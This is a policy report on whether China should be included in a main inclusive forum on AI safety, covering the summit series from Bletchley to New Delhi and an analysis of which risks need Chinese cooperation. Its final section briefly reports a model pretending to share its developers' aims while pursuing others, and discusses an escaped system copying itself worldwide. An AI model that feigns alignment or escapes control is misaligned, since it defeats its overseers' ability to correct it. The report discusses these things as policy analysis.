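# Including China in a Single International Forum on AI Safety

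## How governments came to discuss AI safety at summits

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence with companies and researchers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The United States, China and the European Union have taken part every time, and few meetings about AI include all three. People who follow the subject disagree about whether governments should keep the summits as the main place for talks on safety, move those talks to the United Nations, or leave the serious work to groups of allies.

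British officials built the first summit around frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, repair software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas earlier systems each did one job. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so systems that were at the frontier in 2023 have since fallen behind it. The declaration also covers narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities.

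AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Someone might misuse a model to help make a biological weapon, or a model might malfunction at a task people depend on. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. The governments at Bletchley worried most about deliberate misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

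Safety is one part of AI policy, which also covers bias, jobs, privacy, energy use and poorer countries' access to the technology. Leading researchers had worked on safety for more than a decade before senior politicians took it up. Until then, policy circles had talked mainly about "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Safety and ethics have competed for space on the agenda at every summit since.

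A summit is a meeting of leaders or ministers that lasts a day or two and usually produces a published text. A standing organisation carries on between meetings because it has members, staff, a budget and rules for taking decisions. One example is the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies and which has issued principles on AI since 2019. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. At the time of Bletchley, the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty that the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as the first intergovernmental treaty on AI. A summit can prepare the way for a treaty or an organisation, but the texts from the AI summits create no legal duties.

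### Four summits and their texts

The last four columns show whether each government endorsed the text by putting its name to it. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers met on different days and issued different texts.

| Date | Host | Official theme | Main text | US | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
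| 21 May 2024 (leaders, online) | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22 May 2024 (ministers, in Seoul) | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No, though it attended | Yes | Yes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | "Action": AI in the public interest | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | No | Yes | Yes | No |
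| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | "Impact": welfare and happiness for all | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley summit was small, with about 150 people. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed its declaration, and New Zealand added its name almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. Every country present also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. On the second day, some of the countries agreed with the leading companies that governments should test new models before release. The British chair described them only as "a number of countries", and they were fewer than had endorsed the declaration.

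People make the most mistakes about the Seoul summit. The leaders met by video on 21 May. Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), but China did not. The hosts had invited China only to the next day's meeting of ministers, as Britain had done at Bletchley (a disputed choice). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended that meeting in person and that China joined the discussion of safety. But the official list of endorsers, which has 27 countries and the EU, does not include China.

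Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also lists China among the main participants but not among those that adopted the statement, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The news service MLex reported the same on the day, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Britain gave no reason for China's absence from the text and wrote only that it looked forward to "continued engagement". Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the ministers' list, so China's absence alone is not enough to conclude much.

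Some accounts nonetheless list China as a signatory. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul, which is right only about the companies. Sixteen AI companies from countries including China signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a reader could easily mistake a Chinese company's signature for the Chinese government's. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* undercounts instead, giving Seoul just 11 signatories. That figure is correct for the leaders' declaration but leaves out the broader ministerial statement.

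The Paris summit was larger than its predecessors, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk more about investment and opportunity than about danger. China endorsed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued on 11 February 2025, includes the official list of 60 endorsers: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published an English version with the same 60, while CSIS counts 61. Like the United States and Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list. Their absence drew less attention than the American and British refusals.

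All four governments in the table came back together in New Delhi, for the first time since Bletchley. Reported totals for India's declaration differ because some countries joined later. India's IT ministry counted 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026, which the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the ministry's total to 91 by 24 February, according to the news agency IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 endorsers are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

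The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two countries that joined late. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. The Indian government dates the summit to 18–19 February in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), while some reporters count the whole week of events, from 16 to 21 February.

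### Who runs the series

The AI summit series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal governance, agendas driven by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and argues that this limits what the summits can achieve over the long run. Because each host can rename the event and reorder its subjects, the official theme has changed from safety to action to impact in under three years. France consulted a steering committee of some 30 countries and institutions before the Paris summit, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, but no rule obliges later hosts to do the same.

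The choice of Geneva is typical of how summit hosts are chosen. In January 2026 the Swiss government confirmed that it was willing to host and had the money, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. President Guy Parmelin then announced the choice in New Delhi. The meeting will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape it, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

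The series looks fairly secure, with hosts in place through 2028, but it depends on governments volunteering to host. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. The summits have also become less frequent. Participants at Bletchley planned to meet every six months, and South Korea hosted the next summit on that schedule. Paris followed almost nine months later and New Delhi a year after that. The Geneva summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

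### Invited, attending, endorsing, complying

Much of the argument about China and the summits goes wrong because people treat four different facts as one.

The host of a summit decides which governments to invite and to which parts of the meeting. An invited government decides whether to attend and whom to send, from a president to a junior official. If it endorses a text, it publicly accepts the wording without taking on a legal duty. It complies only if it later does what the text describes. In Seoul, the hosts invited China to one of the two sessions, and China attended that session but endorsed neither text.

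The four do not always come in that order. New Zealand endorsed the Bletchley Declaration although it was not represented at the summit. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement by written vote on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). An endorsement therefore need not reflect anything that happened at the summit. Officials often settle these texts beforehand, and a leader's speech there may have little to do with them.

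Compliance is the hardest of the four to judge, partly because the promises are weak. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit set out, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without precautions. One example was a model that could give real help to a group trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, so a government that produced none would not have broken its promise. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, though its endorsers noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

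A government can also act on a text without endorsing it, which a list of signatures would not show. In Seoul, ministers endorsed a text promising cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China did not endorse it, but around the time of the Paris summit it announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese institute. CSIS cautions that this body does not work in quite the same way as the American and British ones.

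### Which forums count as inclusive

In this report, an inclusive forum is a regular meeting of governments in which at least the United States, China and the EU take part. A universal forum is open to every state, but it is inclusive only if those three take part. The United Nations held a universal forum, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A like-minded group includes only governments that share an alliance or a political system. The G7, in which seven large democracies meet with the EU, is the usual example. It has its own code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

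Governments can also form like-minded groups without leaving a larger forum. The leaders' session in Seoul came close to being such a group. Its eleven participants pledged to promote "democratic values" and backed the G7's code, a day before their ministers met with China. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries.

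Paris meets the definition because the test is taking part, not endorsing the statement. China endorsed it and the United States did not, but the United States sent its vice president, JD Vance. He used the occasion to attack European regulation and left before Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, spoke. A stricter test, under which all three had to endorse the main text, would leave only Bletchley and New Delhi. It would also put forums that discuss contentious issues at a disadvantage, since the surest way to collect every signature is to write a text nobody could object to. The drawback of the looser test is that a summit can pass it while its most powerful participants agree on nothing.

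APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, is not an inclusive forum here either, because the EU does not belong to it. Its first ministerial meeting on digital policy and AI took place in South Korea in 2025, and one of the three sessions was on safety. Officials from both the United States and China attended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025). MLex's *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign* reports that the meeting ended with a joint statement.

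Whether that exclusion is sensible depends on the forum's purpose. If the aim is to bring the two leading AI powers together, APEC is enough, but so is a private meeting between the US and China. The case for requiring the EU's participation is that its AI Act sets rules for companies that sell AI in its market, wherever they are based. A safety standard written without regard to the Act would soon conflict with it.

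The G20 passes the test because all three are members. The Council of the European Union's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence* records that G20 leaders have repeatedly adopted language on AI since 2023. The summit series is therefore not the only inclusive forum that discusses AI, but it is devoted entirely to the subject, while G20 leaders give AI a paragraph or two in statements that also cover trade, debt and other issues.

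"A single forum" could mean a sole venue, the only place where governments discuss AI safety, or a main venue, where the United States, China and the EU regularly take up the subject together while other groups go on meeting. Nobody at Bletchley asked for a sole venue. The governments there resolved to work through existing forums "including future international AI Safety Summits", and the British chair's list of other useful places for discussion included the G20, UNESCO and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. A sole venue would also require the G7 to stop talking about AI, which it shows no sign of doing. A main venue is the more modest proposal and the one worth examining.

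## Britain's invitation to China in 2023 and the argument behind it

The case for including China dates from the summer and autumn of 2023, when Britain was deciding whom to invite to the summit at Bletchley Park. Officials first suggested they would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm that backs AI companies. They then changed their minds, and ministers spent the weeks before the summit defending to their own party the decision to invite China. The reasons they gave were a sentence or two long and left out several steps of the argument.

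### The dispute over the guest list

Researchers argued for inviting China before ministers did. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and soon afterwards GovAI, a British AI policy research organisation, held a small workshop on what it should achieve. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported that several of those present saw the summit as perhaps the only chance to bring China into productive talks. They reasoned that the OECD, the G7 and meetings called by the United States would leave China out by default, while the United Nations includes China but struggles to make progress. They also thought the chance would not last, because China had not yet settled its policy on advanced AI and would more readily accept rules it had helped to write than rules Western states presented to it later.

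Part of this argument looks weaker now that the UN has held its own dialogue on AI and British and Chinese officials have held talks on the subject. The officials met in Beijing in May 2025, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and again a year later, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). A defender of the workshop's view could answer that Bletchley made those talks easier to arrange. Nobody can test the claim about timing, because Britain did invite China at the start.

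Japan objected to the invitation, though the evidence is second-hand. In August, Nikkei cited sources in both governments and reported that Japan had told Britain it would not support inviting China. The Japanese government thought it too early to bring China into top-level talks before the G7 had reached some agreement of its own, and it suggested a summit for G7 leaders only as one alternative. Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relays the Nikkei report and adds a Chinese scholar's less charitable explanation that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion. Air Street Press mentions reports that the United States and the EU also objected, but both attended the summit, as did Japan.

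The timing of the invitation was bad in London because news broke in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, an allegation he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had sanctioned, told Channel 4 News (2023) that China should not be at the summit. According to HuffPost UK, he told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

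On 19 September 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading ...", and this became the official line. The same day, an MP asked how the government had assessed the invitation's effect on national security. The minister Paul Scully's written answer, *China* (2023), repeated Cleverly's sentence almost unchanged and noted that people might misuse frontier AI for biological or cyber attacks, but it did not describe any assessment.

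Sunak defended the invitation himself on 26 October, six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said that any serious plan for AI had to involve "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". This was a weaker claim than Cleverly's, because trying to engage China could be justified even if the attempt failed. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him the same day, asking him to withdraw the invitation.

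China had accepted Britain's invitation but seemed to be leaving itself room to pull out, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). On 17 October the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day President Xi Jinping introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed such barriers.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

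China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for cooperation to reduce the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a University of Southampton commentary. He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use the technology. Henshall reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) that Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, saw signs of tension with Washington in both remarks, and that the second alluded to the chip controls. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2023), reported that the delegation asked for developing countries to have more of a say. China endorsed the declaration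 the same day.

The fullest account of the meeting comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed to help prepare it. He gave evidence a week later to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said China took a full part in the first day. The summit's roundtables covered misuse of AI and its effects on society, and British government researchers began each one by presenting their early work. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording suggested that the person asking was working class.

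On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a meeting where ministers from all 28 countries worked on the plan for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, and Sunak chaired one on testing for a smaller group of governments and AI companies. Wu went to Donelan's meeting, but the British government did not say so. He was missing from the group photograph and the public events, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* revealed on 3 November, citing Wu's ministry, that he had been there. If Clifford is right that only like-minded governments joined Sunak, however, the headline names the wrong meeting.

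Sunak's group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The same eleven held the leaders' session in Seoul six months later. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, records the plans agreed at the 2023 session. Governments would ensure that outside evaluators tested frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. They would share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where people would use the model, and would work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

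The companies agreed to give governments the access they needed for these tests. Britain wanted only to test each model in the form the public would get, and did not ask for the trained parameters. The arrangement was not binding, and Clifford told the committee that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

### Reasons for leaving China out of model testing

Reuters reported that China did not back the agreement on testing and that its technology ministry declined to say why. Clifford told the committee that there had been no disagreement, because Britain had judged early on that it would never be appropriate to discuss the testing with China. The tests were intrusive, he said, and Britain had long-standing security cooperation with the other governments in the room but not with China. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western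 ones did not serve customers inside it, so each set of governments could deal with the companies in its own market.

Other evidence supports Clifford on the timing. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". In September, the Guardian had reported that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit for fear of spying, according to Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). It is therefore more likely that Britain never asked China than that China said no. However, Clifford had helped to organise the summit and had an interest in describing it as harmonious, and the Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British.

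His point about security is stronger than his commercial one. A government that tests whether a model can help plan a biological attack learns something about planning one, and it will share that knowledge only with governments it trusts. The commercial point was weak even in 2023. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs questioning him, remarked that the separation of the two markets could change. That separation also doesn't limit openly released models, which anyone in any country can run. Wu had defended open release the day before.

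Sunak told reporters afterwards that people who had opposed inviting China, or who had said that Britain would never get an agreement with it, were wrong. A week later Donelan went further, telling MPs that critics had said China would not come, would not sign and would not agree to keep collaborating, and that it had done all three (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She was right about the first two, but nobody could know after a week how long the collaboration would last. Nor did this answer Truss, who had predicted that China would not keep its word, rather than that it would stay away.

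### The argument in five premises

Cleverly's reason is not enough to justify a summit, let alone a series of them. Suppose that Britain cannot be safe from AI without China. It does not follow that Britain becomes safer by inviting China to a meeting, because the meeting may achieve nothing. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Governments cannot manage some serious AI risks without China.
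2. The major powers, above all China and the United States, would take part seriously.
3. Meetings of this kind change what governments and companies do.
4. One main forum does this better than several separate ones.
5. Governments can limit the costs of having China present, so that the benefits outweigh them.

The conclusion is that governments should keep one inclusive forum as their main venue for talks on AI safety.

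A government takes part seriously if it sends people who can speak for it and negotiates about the risks themselves, instead of using the meeting to delay its rivals. A change in conduct means acting differently, beyond signing a document. For example, a company might test a model that it would otherwise have released untested, or two governments might start warning each other about accidents. The costs include leaks of sensitive information, weaker texts, less candid discussion and the prestige that a summit gives to every government it invites.

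The conclusion depends on all five claims. If (1) is false, China's presence may still be useful, but a group of allies could do the job alone. If (2) is false, officials from Beijing or Washington will attend but do little else. If (3) is false, the texts will change nothing, even if everyone is sincere. If (4) is false, there is no reason to prefer a main venue to a collection of smaller ones. If (5) is false, the forum does more harm than good.

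The premises also have to be true of the same risks. If China's cooperation were essential for dealing with dangerous open-weight models, but summits influenced only what companies write in their safety policies, premises (1) and (3) would both be true and the argument would still fail.

An argument with many premises is also less likely to be sound than it looks. Someone who thinks each of five premises is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the chance would be somewhat higher, because governments that take a forum seriously are also more likely to act on what they agree there. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, since there may be other reasons to keep the forum.

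Premise (4) had the least support in 2023, even among people who wanted to include China. Huw Roberts, a researcher on AI policy, argued in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that AI would need piecemeal agreements on different harms rather than a single treaty or body covering them all. He wrote that the summit should include China because like-minded countries could already meet at the G7 and elsewhere. Without China, he argued, any measures to stop AI systems from helping people make biological weapons would have a gap, because people could get the same help from Chinese systems.

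Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Henshall that future summits could complement the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. He thought it was good to have "multiple irons in the fire". Garfinkel and Heim come closest to premise (4), but they reported the view that the other forums would exclude China or get stuck. That is a reason to use the one forum that works, but it doesn't do much to show whether one forum is better than several when several work.

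If only (4) fails, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion, which is that governments should keep discussing AI safety with China in some regular setting, and may use more than one. They could discuss some risks at the summits, others at the UN, and the most sensitive in direct talks between the United States and China. But there would be no special reason to choose the summits for these discussions. Cleverly and Sunak did not need even this weaker conclusion in 2023, because they were defending one invitation to one meeting.

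### The case against the invitation

Most of the British objections concerned the invitation's drawbacks, which premise (5) covers. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to aid "its oppression of millions", according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, and Duncan Smith thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Both objected to what the invitation would signal, whatever the meeting achieved. No precaution at the summit could remove that drawback, so a government has to decide whether to accept it. Donelan told MPs that she did not dismiss their grievances but was sure that the invitation was right for the country in the long term.

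Truss also brought up Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment the government had decided in 2020 to remove from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her as writing that this decision should have guided the guest list. The comparison is loose, because Huawei's equipment would have stayed in the network for years, while Wu attended meetings for two days. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said that the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with innovations in AI, which Britain would want to share only with allies, according to City AM's *UK minister*.

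Air Street Press made a more detailed argument about the risks, fearing that China would manipulate a young AI forum as it had other international bodies. China was still breaking promises to open its markets that it had made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. It had tried to move decisions on internet standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where only states can negotiate. It had also made company delegates there take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. At the first World Internet Conference, which China had set up, delegates found a draft communiqué under their hotel doors after midnight and had until eight in the morning to suggest changes.

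These examples are better evidence of China's attempts than of its success, because Air Street also reports that democracies had blocked many of the attempts. The AI summits hold no votes on standards and make no binding rules, so any government has less to capture. The objection would be stronger against a standing organisation.

Less dramatic drawbacks raised at the GovAI workshop included that other governments might attend less enthusiastically and that people might avoid certain subjects in front of Chinese officials. One attendee opposed the invitation because it could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim expected side meetings to solve part of the problem, and Sunak's session on testing was one such meeting.

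Another of Air Street's reasons counts against premise (4). It argued that democracies should first agree among themselves on what they were trying to do, because their experts were still divided over whether to prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to AI. Japan reportedly made much the same objection. Both conflict with the view from the GovAI workshop that China would reject rules it had no part in writing. Bletchley did not settle the disagreement, because Britain included China and also held a separate meeting of allies in the same two days. Air Street also called global governance "a pipe dream" for the time being. If so, premise (3) fails too, because meetings that cannot lead to working rules will not change much.

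Truss attacked premise (3) more bluntly, writing that nobody reasonable would expect China "to abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit". The text was non-binding, so there was little in it to break. Her objection works better as a doubt about whether signing such a text changes any government's behaviour, not just China's. Shen Yi, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times before the summit that most Western countries pay little attention to a declaration once a summit is over.

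On premise (2), whether China would take part seriously, Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control". Air Street noted that China's 2022 rules on synthetic media refer to "correct political direction" and that its later rules on generative AI forbid content that subverts state power. Clifford agreed that Chinese rules were strict partly for political reasons. But a government can pursue both censorship and safety, and one preoccupied with control has its own reasons to fear a model that nobody can correct.

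Air Street's evidence about secrecy is more troubling. Chinese authorities covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. Governments will need to be more open than that if they are to report AI accidents to one another.

Drexel had a different doubt about premise (2). American diplomats had complained to him that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks. He told Henshall that China might likewise be joining talks on AI safety to buy time for its own developers. But he also said that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China", which gave reason to doubt Washington's interest in cooperation too. Trager answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear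 weapons despite their poor relations.

The critics hardly disputed premise (1). The main challenge to it came from American export policy. If chip controls could keep China from building dangerous models, its cooperation would matter much less. Trager saw "a lot of hope" in the US government that the controls would be enough, but Garfinkel and Heim thought they would probably only delay China.

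## Which AI risks need China's cooperation

Premise (1) is that governments cannot manage some serious AI risks without China. How true this is depends on the risk. If a terrorist downloads a Chinese model to help design a weapon, only its developer or the Chinese government could have prevented its release. But China's cooperation would probably make little difference to whether an American laboratory loses control of its own system.

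### Weakest-link and additive problems

Economists sort shared problems by how one actor's effort combines with everyone else's. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer described the weakest-link problem in 1983 with a story about an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. In a storm the water comes in at the lowest point, so everyone is only as safe as the least careful builder. In an additive problem, the outcome depends on the total effort, regardless of who supplies it.

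Suppose three countries put 9, 9 and 2 units of effort into some protection. If the problem is additive, the world gets the sum, 20 units. If it is a weakest-link problem, the world gets the smallest amount, 2 units. If the first country raises its effort to 10, the additive total rises to 21, but the weakest-link protection stays at 2 unless the third country does more.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Ending smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Cutting greenhouse gases is an additive problem. Barrett also discussed what Hirshleifer called best-shot problems, where the strongest single effort protects everyone. If one country can deflect an asteroid, the others don't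 have to do anything.

In an additive problem, China's cooperation matters roughly in proportion to its share of the activity, and other countries can make up for its absence by doing more. In a weakest-link problem, China's share hardly matters once it can build a dangerous system, and other countries can't make up for its absence. The same is true of any other country that can build such a system, so a forum that included China but left out a third capable country would still have a gap.

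Weakest-link problems are sometimes easier to solve than they sound. A country that neglects its part also lowers its own protection, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. If it shares the goal and lacks only money or knowledge, other countries can supply them, as richer countries did with smallpox vaccine. The problem is much harder to solve if a country doesn't share the goal.

### China's computing power and models

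China is a distant second to the United States in computing power. The United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel's first report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate for China. It estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026 the American share of new capacity was 78 per cent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

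The estimates vary because they measure different things. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but it relies more on slower chips, so its share of computing power is smaller. Its share measured by ownership is lower still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025.

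Smuggling makes all of this less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in computing. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan wrote that the top Chinese models trailed the American ones "by several months or more". He attributed the lag partly to American limits on chip exports and partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

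An anonymous dashboard, *US vs China*, cites Stanford University's AI Index 2026 for a narrower gap, with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The recent figure is based on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, which is a poor test of long and difficult work. Chan found that American models still had a clear lead on long tasks that they carry out by themselves.

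China makes the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's own service. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that America needed more open models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

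### Criminal and terrorist misuse

A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and cut them off, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after publication. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Developers who can train a dangerous model must therefore test it before they publish it, and hold it back if it would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A government can require this only of companies it can regulate. This is a weakest-link problem, because a terrorist needs just one suitable model and will take it from whichever developer was least careful. Huw Roberts pointed to the same problem when he argued for inviting China to the Bletchley summit.

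The placement is open to dispute because an attacker needs more than a model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders, hospitals can watch for unusual infections and software makers can repair flaws. These measures help even if a dangerous model is already on the internet, so that part of the protection is additive. Someone who trusts these defences will worry less about what Chinese companies publish. Against biological weapons, they seem a weak substitute for limiting what is published, since an attacker who gets past them once could do enormous harm.

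Governments at a summit could help most here by agreeing on a shared set of tests and a level of danger above which no company should publish a model's parameters. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on such thresholds, but China did not endorse their statement. Governments do share an interest in such limits, at least for biological weapons. Singer (2024) pointed out in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that no government wants a terrorist to be able to make one easily, whichever country built the model.

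Hacking is a harder case because governments hack one another and may want models that are good at it. Both governments also have commercial reasons to encourage open-weight models, so a proposal to restrict only models that fail a test for biological danger would have a better chance than a general limit on publishing weights.

### Loss of control

Developers have seen early signs of behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In 2024 tests cited by Singer, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

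The developers of the most capable systems have to act first, and most of them are American. If the danger grows with a system's abilities, an American developer is more likely than a Chinese one to build the first uncontrollable system. China therefore has at least as much reason to want American cooperation as the United States has to want China's. That is a good argument for a forum that includes both countries, though Cleverly made a different one when he defended inviting China.

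Finding a way to control advanced systems is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory's discovery could serve everyone if shared. Using the method is a weakest-link problem if a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm. A discovery protects nobody until developers apply it, so loss of control is a weakest-link risk overall.

This placement rests on an assumption that nobody can yet test. Stronger systems under human control might be able to contain a weaker one that had escaped. In that case, the conduct of the leading developers would matter far more than that of developers some months behind, and China's cooperation would be useful rather than essential. The opposite view is that an escaped system could copy itself to computers around the world before anyone responded, so even a weaker one would be a problem for everyone.

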